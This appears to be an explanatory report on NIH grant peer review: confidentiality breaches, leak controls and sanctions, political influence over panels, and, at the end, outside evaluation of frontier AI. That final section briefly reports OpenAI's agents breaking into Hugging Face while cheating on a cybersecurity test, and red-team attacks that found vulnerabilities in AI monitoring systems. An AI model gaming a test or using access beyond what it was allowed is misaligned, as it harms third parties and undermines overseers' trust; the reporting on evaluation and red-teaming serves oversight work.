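Many breaches are less dramatic than theft. *Things to See* (Moore, 2019), a notice to researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch, repeats some of NIH's examples: a reviewer has her postdocs write her critiques, tells someone that she reviewed a particular application, or reveals how another member scored it. The postdocs may not intend to steal anything, but NIH has not checked them for conflicts of interest and they have not signed a confidentiality agreement.

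The names of the assigned reviewers and their preliminary scores are especially useful for tampering. Because the assigned reviewers set the range for everyone else's votes, an applicant who knew their names could approach three people instead of 30, and could tell from the scores which ones needed persuading.

### How NIH limits access and looks for leaks

Most of what is publicly known about NIH's controls comes from *NIH Has Acted To Protect Confidential Information Handled by Peer Reviewers* (2020), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for NIH's parent department. The office found that reviewers had to sign a nondisclosure certification before each meeting and could not use NIH's online system until they did. NIH (2021) tells reviewers to keep materials in a secure place, never share their passwords and report a lost password immediately.

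These controls keep unauthorized people from reading the applications. They do much less to stop a legitimate reader from forwarding a file, so NIH relies mainly on other reviewers to report it. NIH staff told the inspectors that reviewers have a stake in keeping applications private because most of them hold or have held NIH grants. That is true of most reviewers, but a reviewer who benefits from a leak has the opposite interest, and the people most likely to notice the leak may be her friends.

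An integrity officer handles each report and collects evidence from the accuser, such as emails, voicemails and text messages. NIH can also ask the accused reviewer's university to search her work email.

NIH also logs downloads in its Forensics Dashboard, which shows staff which reviewers downloaded applications, scores and meeting notes, and when. After a leak, staff can use it to narrow the list of suspects. But the logs don't show what a reviewer did with a file, and most of the panel will have had a good reason to open it. In 2019 NIH used the dashboard only on a limited basis and was still considering whether it could detect breaches as they happened.

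At that time NIH required only new reviewers to attend a briefing on confidentiality. The inspector general recommended regular training for all reviewers, and NIH (2023) made it compulsory for meetings from early 2024. Reviewers must take a 30-minute module on integrity and another on bias once every three years, and they can't open their assigned applications until they have. The requirement covers more than 90% of NIH's review meetings. NIH confirmed in August 2026 that it still applies.

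The integrity module includes acted scenarios, such as an applicant lobbying a reviewer who is visiting his university to give a seminar. Over 90% of reviewers said the module helped them recognize breaches and respond to requests for confidential information. They answered right after the training, so the figure does not measure whether the training reduced leaks.

### The ban on generative AI tools

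In April 2023 the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard another scientist at a conference praise ChatGPT for helping to draft NIH critiques. Kaiser (2023), in *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, reports that other listeners nodded. A reviewer could simply paste in parts of an application and ask for an evaluation. Siegle wrote a letter about it, which probably contributed to the ban NIH announced that June.

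NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques. NIH says nobody can guarantee where the tools send the data, who sees it or how anyone might use it later. Reviewers must certify that they will comply. NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, but she must tell the official in charge before using it.

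The ban still appears to be in force. NIH prints "RESCINDED" at the top of notices it has withdrawn, including its confidentiality notice (NIH, 2014), and the AI notice had no such label in August 2026. *CORE AI policy 2026* (AAO-HNS, 2025), from a society of ear, nose and throat surgeons, also treats the ban as current.

NIH's reason applies less well to a model that runs entirely on the reviewer's own computer, because the application never leaves it. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) covers this case for a different reason. It forbids reviewers from using even a local AI summary in place of reading the proposal, because understanding and judging it is their own job. It also lets reviewers use AI to polish their language if they reveal nothing from the proposal. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* has a narrower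 rule, which bars reviewers from uploading proposals to tools the agency has not approved.

Private tools may also carry some risk. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that a confidential manuscript could affect such a tool's output when the reviewer later uses it for her own research. They edit medical journals that forbid reviewers to use AI, and they note that a journal cannot verify which kind of tool a reviewer has used. NIH has much the same difficulty, because its dashboard retrieves records from NIH's own computers and would not show what a reviewer pasted into another program at home.

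### Sanctions

When NIH finds a breach, it can notify the reviewer's university, end her service or refer the case to investigators, including the inspector general. It can also seek her government-wide suspension or debarment, which would stop her from receiving any federal funds. If a breach has affected a review, NIH may withdraw the application or defer it to a later round.

Debarment is probably the threat that matters most to a scientist who depends on grants. Losing her place on a panel is a mild punishment unless her employer or colleagues hear about it, because she loses little money and avoids a lot of work.

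Criminal law applies less directly. Reviewers sign the confidentiality certification under penalty of perjury, and NIH cites the federal law against false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. That law covers knowing and willful falsehoods, so it seems to fit a reviewer who lied on the form better than one who signed sincerely and leaked information a month later. The Trade Secrets Act punishes the disclosure itself with a fine or up to a year in prison, but NIH lists it among the laws for federal employees. Most study section members are not employees, which makes them easier to recruit but may also exempt them from the Act.

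### What the inspector general found

The inspector general reported these actions by NIH, with figures up to November 2019:

| Action by NIH | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Barred reviewers for breaching confidentiality | 77 reviewers | In effect in November 2019 |
| Ended the service of reviewers who had disclosed confidential information and also had undisclosed foreign affiliations | 10 reviewers | February 2018 to November 2019 |
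| Referred a reviewer for suspension or debarment | 1 reviewer | October 2019 |
| Dissolved study sections over systemic collusion | 2 panels | 2017 and 2018 |

A reviewer whom NIH marks "Do Not Use" cannot serve again until NIH removes the mark. Among the ten reviewers with foreign affiliations, some had shared critiques or their NIH passwords with colleagues, and some had passed confidential information to foreign entities. Two had been selected for the Thousand Talents plan, a Chinese government program that recruits scientists working abroad. At least two universities dismissed faculty members who had leaked information from applications while serving as reviewers.

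After NIH dissolved the two panels, different reviewers reassessed all of their applications. The inspector general says little about what the members had done. *Misconduct in proposal review process*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, describes a case whose dates fit the first panel. NIH was investigating 60 suspected breaches, all from one panel in a single round. There was evidence that applicants had offered panel members favors for good reviews. Applicants had also learned their preliminary scores and the names of their assigned reviewers before the meeting. In one instance, an NIH support staff member had improperly changed a score.

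Richard Nakamura, who then ran CSR, said the effect of the tampering was "sufficiently ambiguous" that NIH had to redo the reviews. NIH can't discard only the suspect scores, because an application's percentile depends on how it compares with others. Honest applicants whose proposals went to that panel also had to wait for a second review.

The inspector general also looked at researchers accused of hiding foreign ties. NIH considered the allegations against 207 of them potentially substantiated, and 129 of these had served as reviewers in 2018 or 2019. NIH had barred 47 of the 129 from reviewing. It did not respond when the inspector general asked about the other 82.

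The allegations against those 82 concerned undisclosed affiliations, and a scientist who fails to report a foreign post has not necessarily shown anyone an application. NIH may have cleared some of them or still been investigating, but it did not explain this to its own watchdog, so nobody outside NIH can tell whether it had a good reason to let them keep reviewing.

NIH supplied all of these figures, and the inspectors did not verify them or check whether staff followed the rules they described in interviews.

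### Foreign ties and ethnic profiling

NIH's scrutiny of foreign ties led to worries that it was profiling scientists by race and ethnicity. According to the inspector general, NIH staff were also concerned about relations with foreign scientists because of this perception. The inspector general's report does not give the ethnicity or nationality of the people NIH investigated, so it cannot show whether profiling took place.

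It does show how profiling could happen. NIH's training for scientific review officers (SROs) discussed foreign affiliation only once, on the question of whether to choose a reviewer with academic posts in both the United States and China. SROs told the inspectors they would not know how to identify undue foreign influence. An SRO who has heard about a threat from China but has no reliable way to recognize it may avoid inviting people with Chinese names or collaborators.

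That would be unfair and a poor way to find leaks. Suppose 2,000 of NIH's roughly 27,000 reviewers had professional ties to China, and all ten confirmed cases came from this group. An SRO who assumed that everyone with such ties was a leaker would be wrong about 1,990 of the 2,000, or 99.5%. If NIH had missed nine leakers for every one it caught, she would still be wrong about 95% of the group. In a small field, she might also lose one of the few reviewers who understood an application.

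The inspector general recommended that NIH focus its oversight on risks identified by analyzing actual breaches. For example, NIH could watch more closely when an application contained especially sensitive or commercially valuable material. This is less likely to lead to profiling because it is based on what someone might want to steal rather than where a reviewer has worked. NIH agreed with the recommendation.

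### Why 77 out of 27,000 is not a leak rate

Dividing the 77 barred reviewers by NIH's roughly 27,000 reviewers gives about 0.3%. This does not mean that 0.3% of reviewers leak.

The 77 are people whom NIH had caught and was still barring in November 2019. The figure is too low because it leaves out anyone who leaked unnoticed or whose bar NIH had already lifted. But NIH may have imposed the 77 bars over many years, while 27,000 is roughly the number of people reviewing at one time. Far more people must have served over the whole period, so the share NIH caught is probably smaller than 0.3%. Someone who forwarded 50 applications also counts the same as someone who mentioned one score to a friend.

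NIH gave the inspectors the number of breaches that involved undisclosed foreign affiliations but not the total number, citing limitations in its data. No later official count of barred reviewers appears to be public.

The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Survey Report* (2023) covers 6,206 reviewers who took the integrity training before meetings in late 2022. About 12% (roughly 745 people) said they had encountered or suspected at least one breach in the past year, and 59% of those had not reported it to NIH. Over half of all respondents thought breaches were at least a moderate problem.

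The survey result also doesn't measure how often leaks occur. The breach that respondents mentioned most often in their comments was a reviewer telling the panel that she had reviewed an earlier version of the same application, which they thought was almost always accidental. If 20 people heard the remark, one breach could produce 20 positive answers. Some respondents had also just learned from the training that such remarks were against the rules. The SRO was usually in the room, which explains some of the failure to report.

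The survey probably misses many of the most harmful breaches, because people who trade favors in private have no witnesses. One respondent did remember hearing a prominent investigator promise, ten years earlier, to "take care of" a friend's upcoming application. Several experienced reviewers thought breaches had become less common. Twenty respondents asked CSR to contact them about a specific concern, and four of the cases were detailed enough to pass on to its integrity officer.

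### How the risk grows with the number of readers

The true rate is unknown, but we can still work out how the risk depends on the number of people with access. Suppose each of *n* people leaks a particular application with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.3%, the chance is about 0.9% with three readers and 5.8% with twenty. The table also shows lower and higher values of *p*. Its last column uses 75 people, the number who would serve on a 20-seat panel over 12 years if nobody returned.

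| Assumed risk per person | 3 people | 20 people | 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 20.2% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% |

The 0.3% here is an assumption, and its resemblance to 77 divided by 27,000 is not evidence for it. It is probably too high for an ordinary application, because a standing member who read nine applications at each of three meetings a year would have a nearly 8% chance of leaking at least one of them each year. It might be too low for an application that described a valuable drug.

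The assumption that reviewers act independently is also doubtful here, as it was for conflicts of interest. Suppose the 20 members of a panel either all collude, with probability 0.3%, or all keep the secret. The chance of a leak is then only 0.3% instead of 5.8%, but no honest member would be left to report it. Because NIH depends on reviewers to report one another, such a leak could last much longer.

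NIH could reduce the risk by showing the full application only to the three assigned reviewers. But the other members also vote, and they would have to rely entirely on what those three told them. They could no longer spot flaws in the methods themselves, and a friend of the applicant among the three would have more influence over the result.

### What rotation does

Rotation makes it harder for reviewers to keep trading favors. A reviewer who helps a colleague usually wants something in return, and she can be less sure of getting it if one of them will soon leave the panel. NIH already sends a standing member's own applications to a different panel, so she may have to wait until her term ends for the colleague to return the favor.

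When a reviewer's term ends, some of her colleagues stay on the panel. On a 20-seat panel that replaces five members a year, 15 of the people who served with her remain in the first year after she leaves, ten in the second, five in the third, and none in the fourth. An alliance within the panel therefore weakens gradually, and its members may still meet at conferences or as temporary reviewers elsewhere.

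The known cases also suggest that reviewers can collude without a long alliance. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the panel with 60 suspected breaches was made up of reviewers with little experience of NIH's standards. Jacobson, however, remarked that tampering was disproportionately common among very frequent reviewers, which suggests the opposite problem. Rotation may help with people who have become too comfortable, but it also brings in newcomers who may not know the rules or may not feel able to refuse a senior colleague. The compulsory training helps by giving newcomers a way to respond.

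Rotation also affects secrecy when a scientist revises and resubmits a rejected application. Each submission normally goes to one panel in one round, but if she resubmits a year later, five new members may read the revision, and 25 people will have seen the project instead of 20. Under the 0.3% assumption, the chance of a leak rises from 5.8% to 7.2%.

This assumes that people who kept the secret the first time add no risk when they read the project again. If every reading carried a new 0.3% risk, 40 readings would give about an 11% chance of a leak, whether or not the panel changed. Rotation increases the risk only to the extent that the risk depends on how many people know the secret rather than on how often they read the project.

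Over a longer period, the difference could be large. A laboratory that described the same secret method in every application for 12 years might show it to 75 people, with about a 20% chance of a leak. But academic scientists usually publish their methods long before that, and an application is much less valuable to a rival once the results are out. For most NIH applications, the extra risk from rotation is therefore probably small.

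Many people have still seen confidential work. *Strengthening Peer Review through Training* (Mintzer, 2024) reports that 34,499 reviewers had completed the version of CSR's integrity training introduced in 2022 by September 2024. A member still remembers what she read after her term ends, even though NIH can close her account.

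## How much control NIH leadership has over the panels

A study section depends on NIH even if its members have no ties to the applicants. The agency appoints the members, writes the rules for their meetings and decides how much their scores count when it awards money. Leaders who wanted particular research funded or refused could appoint different people or give less weight to the panel's scores, without corrupting any reviewer. The authority that appoints a panel can therefore capture it, although capture usually means that those under review have gained influence over their reviewers.

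The NIH director has long signed every nomination of a standing panel member, and the directors of the institutes have long made the final funding decisions. Since early 2025, NIH has given its central leadership more control over how panels work and made awards depend less on scores.

### One office for every panel

In March 2025 NIH announced that CSR would take over all first-level review, and CSR did so within three months. Reed writes in *One Year Later* that NIH had until then run 24 separate review offices, some of which handled fewer than 300 applications a year. The institutes' offices reviewed about 23% of applications with about half of the review staff, so they used more than three times as many staff per application as CSR. NIH estimated the savings at more than $65 million a year, according to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research*.

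27unihted calls the workload comparison misleading, because the institutes reviewed many of the large, multi-part projects that take the most staff time. Economies of scale must explain some of the difference, since even an office with 300 applications needs managers and training. But neither side compares the cost of reviewing the same type of application in both places, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from scale.

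NIH also expected more consistent reviews. All the offices followed the same policies, but their practices varied, and SROs now share one set of guidelines and training. CSR can group applications by subject, whichever institute would pay for them, so that similar projects compete directly. According to 27unihted, the drawback is that applications answering the same funding call may now go to different panels, which makes them harder for the institute to compare.

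Centralization made panels more independent of the institutes that award the grants. Previously, an institute could write a funding call, recruit the reviewers and choose the winners. Noni Byrnes, then CSR's director, said the change would reduce the potential for bias by separating review from funding. Carrie Wolinetz, a former adviser to NIH's director, told Axios that the discussions predated the Trump administration and that centralized review was "not a bad thing at all" as policy. The biologist Carl Bergstrom feared a "power grab" that would let the administration influence individual awards.

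CSR does not choose which applications to fund, so the move could not have that effect by itself. But it removed some internal checks on how panels work. According to 27unihted, before 2025 a committee of review officials from across NIH advised on changes to review policy, and the institutes' directors had to approve them. CSR no longer needs the directors' approval. In January 2026, for example, NIH ended the separate deadlines for AIDS research, which affected more than 2,000 applications a year. The group says NIH did not ask for public comment or consult the institutes with large AIDS programs.

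CSR also lost its main source of outside advice. A council of scientists from outside NIH had met regularly since 2011 to advise CSR's director, but 27unihted reports that NIH abolished it on April 1, 2025. NIH may not have singled out peer review. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that HHS disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in fiscal year 2024.

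The council could only advise, so losing it did not remove a veto. But CSR's director had to explain policies to it, and some of the public information about "super-reviewers" came from its meetings. CSR still releases similar figures, as Jacobson did in 2026, but it can now choose which ones to release and when.

### The end of funding cutoffs

Many institutes used to set a payline, a percentile within which they expected to fund nearly every application. In November 2025 NIH announced the Unified Funding Strategy, under which institutes are to weigh the full peer review alongside their priorities, strategic plans and budgets. R&D World's *What the NIH’s new funding model means for your lab* reports that NIH no longer permits paylines and that each institute must justify its individual decisions.

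At a webinar in August 2026, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, compared an institute to a baseball team that already has a shortstop and needs a center fielder. In *NIH Directors Decide, Except When HHS Says No*, the Substack writer formernih quotes his argument and disputes much else that NIH's leaders said that day. The analogy is reasonable, because the ten best-scoring applications might include four on the same protein and none on a neglected disease. Panels also vary in how well they recognize quality, as Li found.

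Institutes already had some room for such choices. About half of them allowed staff to depart from the order of scores, according to Good Morning America, but staff rarely did so in the years Li studied. A payline also made departures easy to see. If an institute rejected an application at the 3rd percentile when its payline was the 9th, the applicant knew that something other than the score had determined the decision.

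The blogger DrugMonkey suspects that scores already had less influence on funding decisions in fiscal year 2026. DrugMonkey looked up the awards from a study section they had served on and found few, though many more applications had probably scored in the single digits. The shortage of money could explain this just as well.

### The proposal to withhold scores

On August 14, 2026, hours after that webinar, NIH proposed to stop releasing overall impact scores and percentiles. Panel members would still score the applications they discussed, and NIH would still average the scores, but only to sort applications into three categories:

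- **Most competitive** would cover the top 25% of scores.
- **Competitive** would cover the next 25%.
- **Not discussed** would cover everything else.

Applicants, program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see the category but not the score behind it. They would still receive the written critiques, the summary of the discussion and the assigned reviewers' scores for each factor.

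Suppose an institute receives 100 applications and can fund 13, about NIH's recent success rate. The panel would place 25 in the top category. The institute could then fund any 13 of those 25, even the 13 with the worst scores, without appearing to depart from the panel's advice. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) warned that peer review would function "more as an eligibility screen" than as the main scientific basis for awards.

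NIH argues that scores are estimates that cannot separate applications finely, that staff rely on them too heavily, and that the National Science Foundation and other federal funders already manage without them. The imprecision of scores is a good reason to ignore the difference between the 5th percentile and the 7th, but not to hide the difference between the 1st and the 24th, which is much less likely to be noise.

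Staff might also rebuild the rankings themselves. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, predicts undocumented "shadow rankings" drawn from the critiques. The factor scores would make this easier, because in Jacobson's regression the scores for importance and rigor closely track the overall score. But those scores come from the three assigned reviewers, so a ranking built on them would leave out the rest of the panel's votes.

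The proposal was still pending in early November 2026. Comments closed on October 13, and NIH has promised to publish an analysis of them. The Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, posted on November 3, describes no decision. NIH confirmed in September that discussed applications would keep their overall scores in the January 2027 round. The temporary rules would also interfere with the new categories. Panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, so most applications in the "competitive" band would have no final score to sort by.

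### Political checks after peer review

The strongest evidence of political influence concerns "Status 19", a stage that follows review by the study section and the advisory council. Formernih, who was an NIH program officer for 22 years, summarizes June 2026 reporting on it by *Nature*. NIH once used the stage to give congressional staff advance notice of awards in their districts. According to *Nature*, senior NIH officials and political appointees at HHS now examine every application that reaches it and can send back projects that an institute's director has approved. One application carried a comment that the study would "end up in a Congressional waste report".

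*Nature* also described software that searches applications for 235 terms, including "racism" and "fossil fuel". Staff must renegotiate or drop a project that contains one. An NIH spokesperson denied that the agency bans words or bases funding decisions on them. *Nature* relied on internal documents as well as anonymous officials, so the denial is hard to accept in full, but the documents may not show how often someone lost a grant because of a term.

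According to one program officer's analysis, 57% of grants awaiting their next year of funding cleared Status 19 within ten days in fiscal year 2026, compared with more than 95% in each of the three previous years. Extra screening would cause this delay, but so could the loss of staff.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has also overruled panels after an award. In the summer of 2026 he terminated a $9.6 million study of cognitive aging among low-income African American residents of Pittsburgh, after the researchers had spent $7 million. He objected that the study relied on subjective survey data and that neighborhood conditions such as unemployment fell outside biomedical research. NIH's leaders are entitled to interpret whether its mission covers neighborhood conditions, but NIH asks study sections to assess methods such as the use of survey data.

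Other plans would go further but have not taken effect. In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule requiring political appointees to review discretionary grants across the government. Congress has barred OMB from finalizing it through December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). In November, more than 100 organizations complained that other agencies were copying parts of the rule anyway, as reported in Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

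The White House also considered an executive order to give OMB discretion over NIH's grants. It dropped the plan in September after senior senators objected, according to an unnamed source in Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) says the order could return in another form. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that leading senators from both parties are discussing how to protect merit-based grantmaking at NIH in the next spending bill.

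### Whether NIH has removed reviewers for political reasons

NIH has dismissed members of several other expert bodies before their terms ended. In spring 2025 it removed 43 of the roughly 200 scientists on the boards that evaluate its own laboratories. One of them, Stephanie Borgland, was due to serve until June 2028, according to The Transmitter's *Acting NIH director dismisses five neuroscientists from advisory boards*. Daily Herald's *Women, minorities fired in purge of NIH science review boards* reports that NIH gave no reasons and that 38 of the 43 were female, Black or Hispanic, according to a count by a dozen board chairs. Even if two-thirds of all members had belonged to those groups, a random selection of 43 would include 38 or more people from the groups less than one time in a thousand. The pattern is therefore very unlikely to be chance, although it does not establish the motive.

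FASEB's *Washington Update* recounts a July 2025 report in *Science* that NIH had removed all ten members of the committee that advises its director. NIH has also intervened in the advisory councils, which carry out the second level of grant review. Environmental Health News' *Trump’s NIH shake-up pushes out vetted scientists and leaves grant panels understaffed*, a summary of *Nature*'s reporting, says NIH turned away nominees who had passed two years of vetting. Staff received internal emails instructing them to check candidates' social media posts and links to diversity programs. *Nature*, as quoted in Jezebel's *NIH Is Tightening Its Ideological Noose*, also reported that staff had to nominate people "aligned with the priorities" of the administration.

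No comparable case is publicly known for study sections. 27unihted tries to list every harmful change to NIH peer review since January 2025, and it names nobody whom NIH removed from a study section or refused a seat for political reasons. This is some evidence that it has not happened often, since the group's members work or used to work in NIH peer review. But a refusal would be hard to detect. A scientist may never learn that an SRO considered nominating her, and an SRO who expects leadership to reject a name may not put it forward.

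Some scientists have also declined invitations to review because of the politicization of NIH or cuts to their own funding, according to 27unihted. If the administration's critics decline most often, the panels will become more sympathetic to the administration even if no one at NIH rejects a nominee.

### Why rotation does not protect a panel from NIH

Rotation weakens alliances between reviewers and applicants, but it also gives whoever appoints the reviewers regular chances to change the panel. On a 20-seat study section with staggered four-year terms, NIH could replace ten members in two years and all 20 in four without dismissing anyone. It could also leave the seats empty. The *Final Letter to HHS on Understaffing of NIH Advisory Councils* from Rep. DelBene's office cites a *Nature* report that key NIH review panels were due to lose all their members by the end of 2026. Longer terms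 would slow the turnover, and a rule that members stay until their successors arrive would prevent empty panels.

Security of tenure would protect panel members during their terms. The agency could remove a member only for a stated cause, such as a breach of confidentiality, and someone outside the agency could review the decision. Fixed terms alone are not enough. In April 2026 the administration dismissed the whole National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, even though its members serve staggered six-year terms. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* notes that only Congress can abolish the board, but this did not protect its members from dismissal.

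Courts can help, but they may act too late. A federal judge ruled in 2026 that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., broke the law on advisory boards when he fired all 17 members of a vaccine committee in 2025. By then, their replacements had already changed the childhood vaccine schedule, according to Health Policy Watch's *A string of erratic decisions National Science Foundation advisory board abruptly dismissed*.

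Publishing a panel's roster lets outsiders see when its membership changes. Spotila could check the ME/CFS panels only because she eventually obtained the names. But outsiders can also use rosters to lobby or threaten reviewers. NIH can limit that danger by naming a panel's members without saying who read which application. A roster doesn't list the people NIH refused to appoint, so outsiders would also need to know how many nominees leadership rejected and why.

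Even members with secure seats have little influence if officials can ignore them unnoticed. If the agency had to explain departures from a panel's advice, it would still make the final decision, but others could judge its reasons. The Unified Funding Strategy already requires institutes to justify their choices, so NIH could publish the number of awards made out of score order, with the reasons, without revealing anything about the applications it rejected. Marcum would go further and publish every application's scores, which would expose unsuccessful applicants to their competitors. Either policy would require the overall scores. If NIH withholds them even from the institutes, officials choosing between two "most competitive" applications won't know when they have departed from the panel's advice.

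## Who reviews AI systems from outside today

As far as is publicly known, no rotating panel of academics examines frontier AI models the way a study section examines grant applications. Existing arrangements either recruit academics but don't have them examine the models directly, or use professional testers. The table compares the main arrangements as of late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | How long they serve | What they may see | Force of their findings |
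|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Two years, renewable | Information they request about general-purpose models | Advice and formal alerts to the regulator |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | The university | One round of grants at a time | Research proposals | No grant money until the review is complete |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, as employer | As staff | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Advisory |
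| Embedded evaluators | The developer picks the organization | Weeks or months | Some internal models, documents and staff | Public reports, sometimes redacted |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | One audit a year | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Published summary and redacted report |

### The EU's scientific panel

The closest parallel to a study section is the panel that helps enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. On June 1, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 outside experts to the panel for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). Some are academics, including three at a Cambridge research center on the future of intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. Others come from engineering and technical auditing.

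Panel members advise the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They can request information and formally alert the office to a risk that could affect the whole Union. The office then decides what to do. Members do not score models or decide whether a company may release one.

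A panel member may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during the term, and the Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. NIH also counts ties from recent years, but it keeps recusals private. An expert who left an AI company the week before her appointment would pass the EU's employment test, though outsiders could object if her declaration mentioned the job.

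The panel's rotation is weaker than NIH's. Its members all started on the same day, so their terms all end in 2028. The panel would lose all its experience at once if the Commission renewed no one, and there would be no rotation if it renewed everyone. NIH avoids both outcomes by replacing a quarter of a study section each year.

Nationality also restricts the choice of experts. The panel must have at least one expert, and at most three, from each EU country and each associated country in the European Economic Area. Since there are 27 members and three associates, the minimum fixes the nationality of half the seats. At least 80% of the experts must come from these countries or others in the European Free Trade Association, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Americans. These limits stop a few large countries from dominating the panel, but a small country may have only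 a handful of people who understand frontier models and have no contract with a company that makes them.

### Stanford's review of research proposals

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review uses panels of faculty to judge AI research, but only the university's own. American universities already have institutional review boards, which can block a study but consider only the people who take part in it. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* explains that the newer review covers harm to everyone else, for example from an algorithm that makes criminal sentencing less fair.

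*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a process in which applicants for funding write a short statement of their project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The funding program first judges scientific merit and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund. A faculty panel from several disciplines then decides whether the statement is adequate, and the program releases the money only after the process is complete. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey of the researchers, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

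These are good results for a new procedure, but they measure whether researchers accepted the review and found it useful, not whether it prevented harm. The respondents also knew they might need the panel's clearance again.

The review seems to have lasted at least five years. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), describes it as a requirement for the institute's research grants.

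NIH would exclude many of the Stanford reviewers because they work at the applicant's institution. Sharing an employer probably matters less here, because the panel does not rank proposals against one another, so a reviewer gains little by blocking a colleague. Funding is a larger obstacle to copying the model. Stanford's panel has influence because researchers need the grant, but a frontier developer pays for its own research, so a panel with no legal powers would have nothing to withhold.

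### Government and nonprofit testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with its own technical staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with the British institute, its American counterpart and several private laboratories. Outside assessors received early versions of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and the final release candidates. Early access gives a company time to fix what testers find. OpenAI said it reports their findings in the documents that accompany its models "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings to include.

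A permanent team can keep secrets more easily than a rotating panel. If the same 20 people do the testing for 12 years, only those 20 learn the secrets, while up to 75 people would learn them on a rotating panel with 20 seats. But a government's own staff depend on that government even more than NIH's reviewers depend on NIH.

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a US nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and reviews companies' safety claims. In early 2026 it assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier evaluations received.

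METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports resemble peer review more closely. For its March 2026 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR used this evidence again when it reviewed part of Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) updated that second review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. This suggests an outside reviewer can change what a company says about its risks, at least when the company has agreed to the review.

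The strongest evidence that outsiders find problems companies miss comes from tests of the systems that monitor AI agents. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, after a METR employee worked there for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

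Three weeks is not long, and investigators sometimes get much less. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated. They were first given two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

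Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. But a single breach of an evaluator that works with several rival developers could expose confidential information from all of them.

### The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026

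After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate or hold equity in it.

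Accenture is a difficult case under that standard. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not be strictly dependent, but it could lose business by publishing a harsh report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

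OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements, Mother Jones, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
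| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss anything | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

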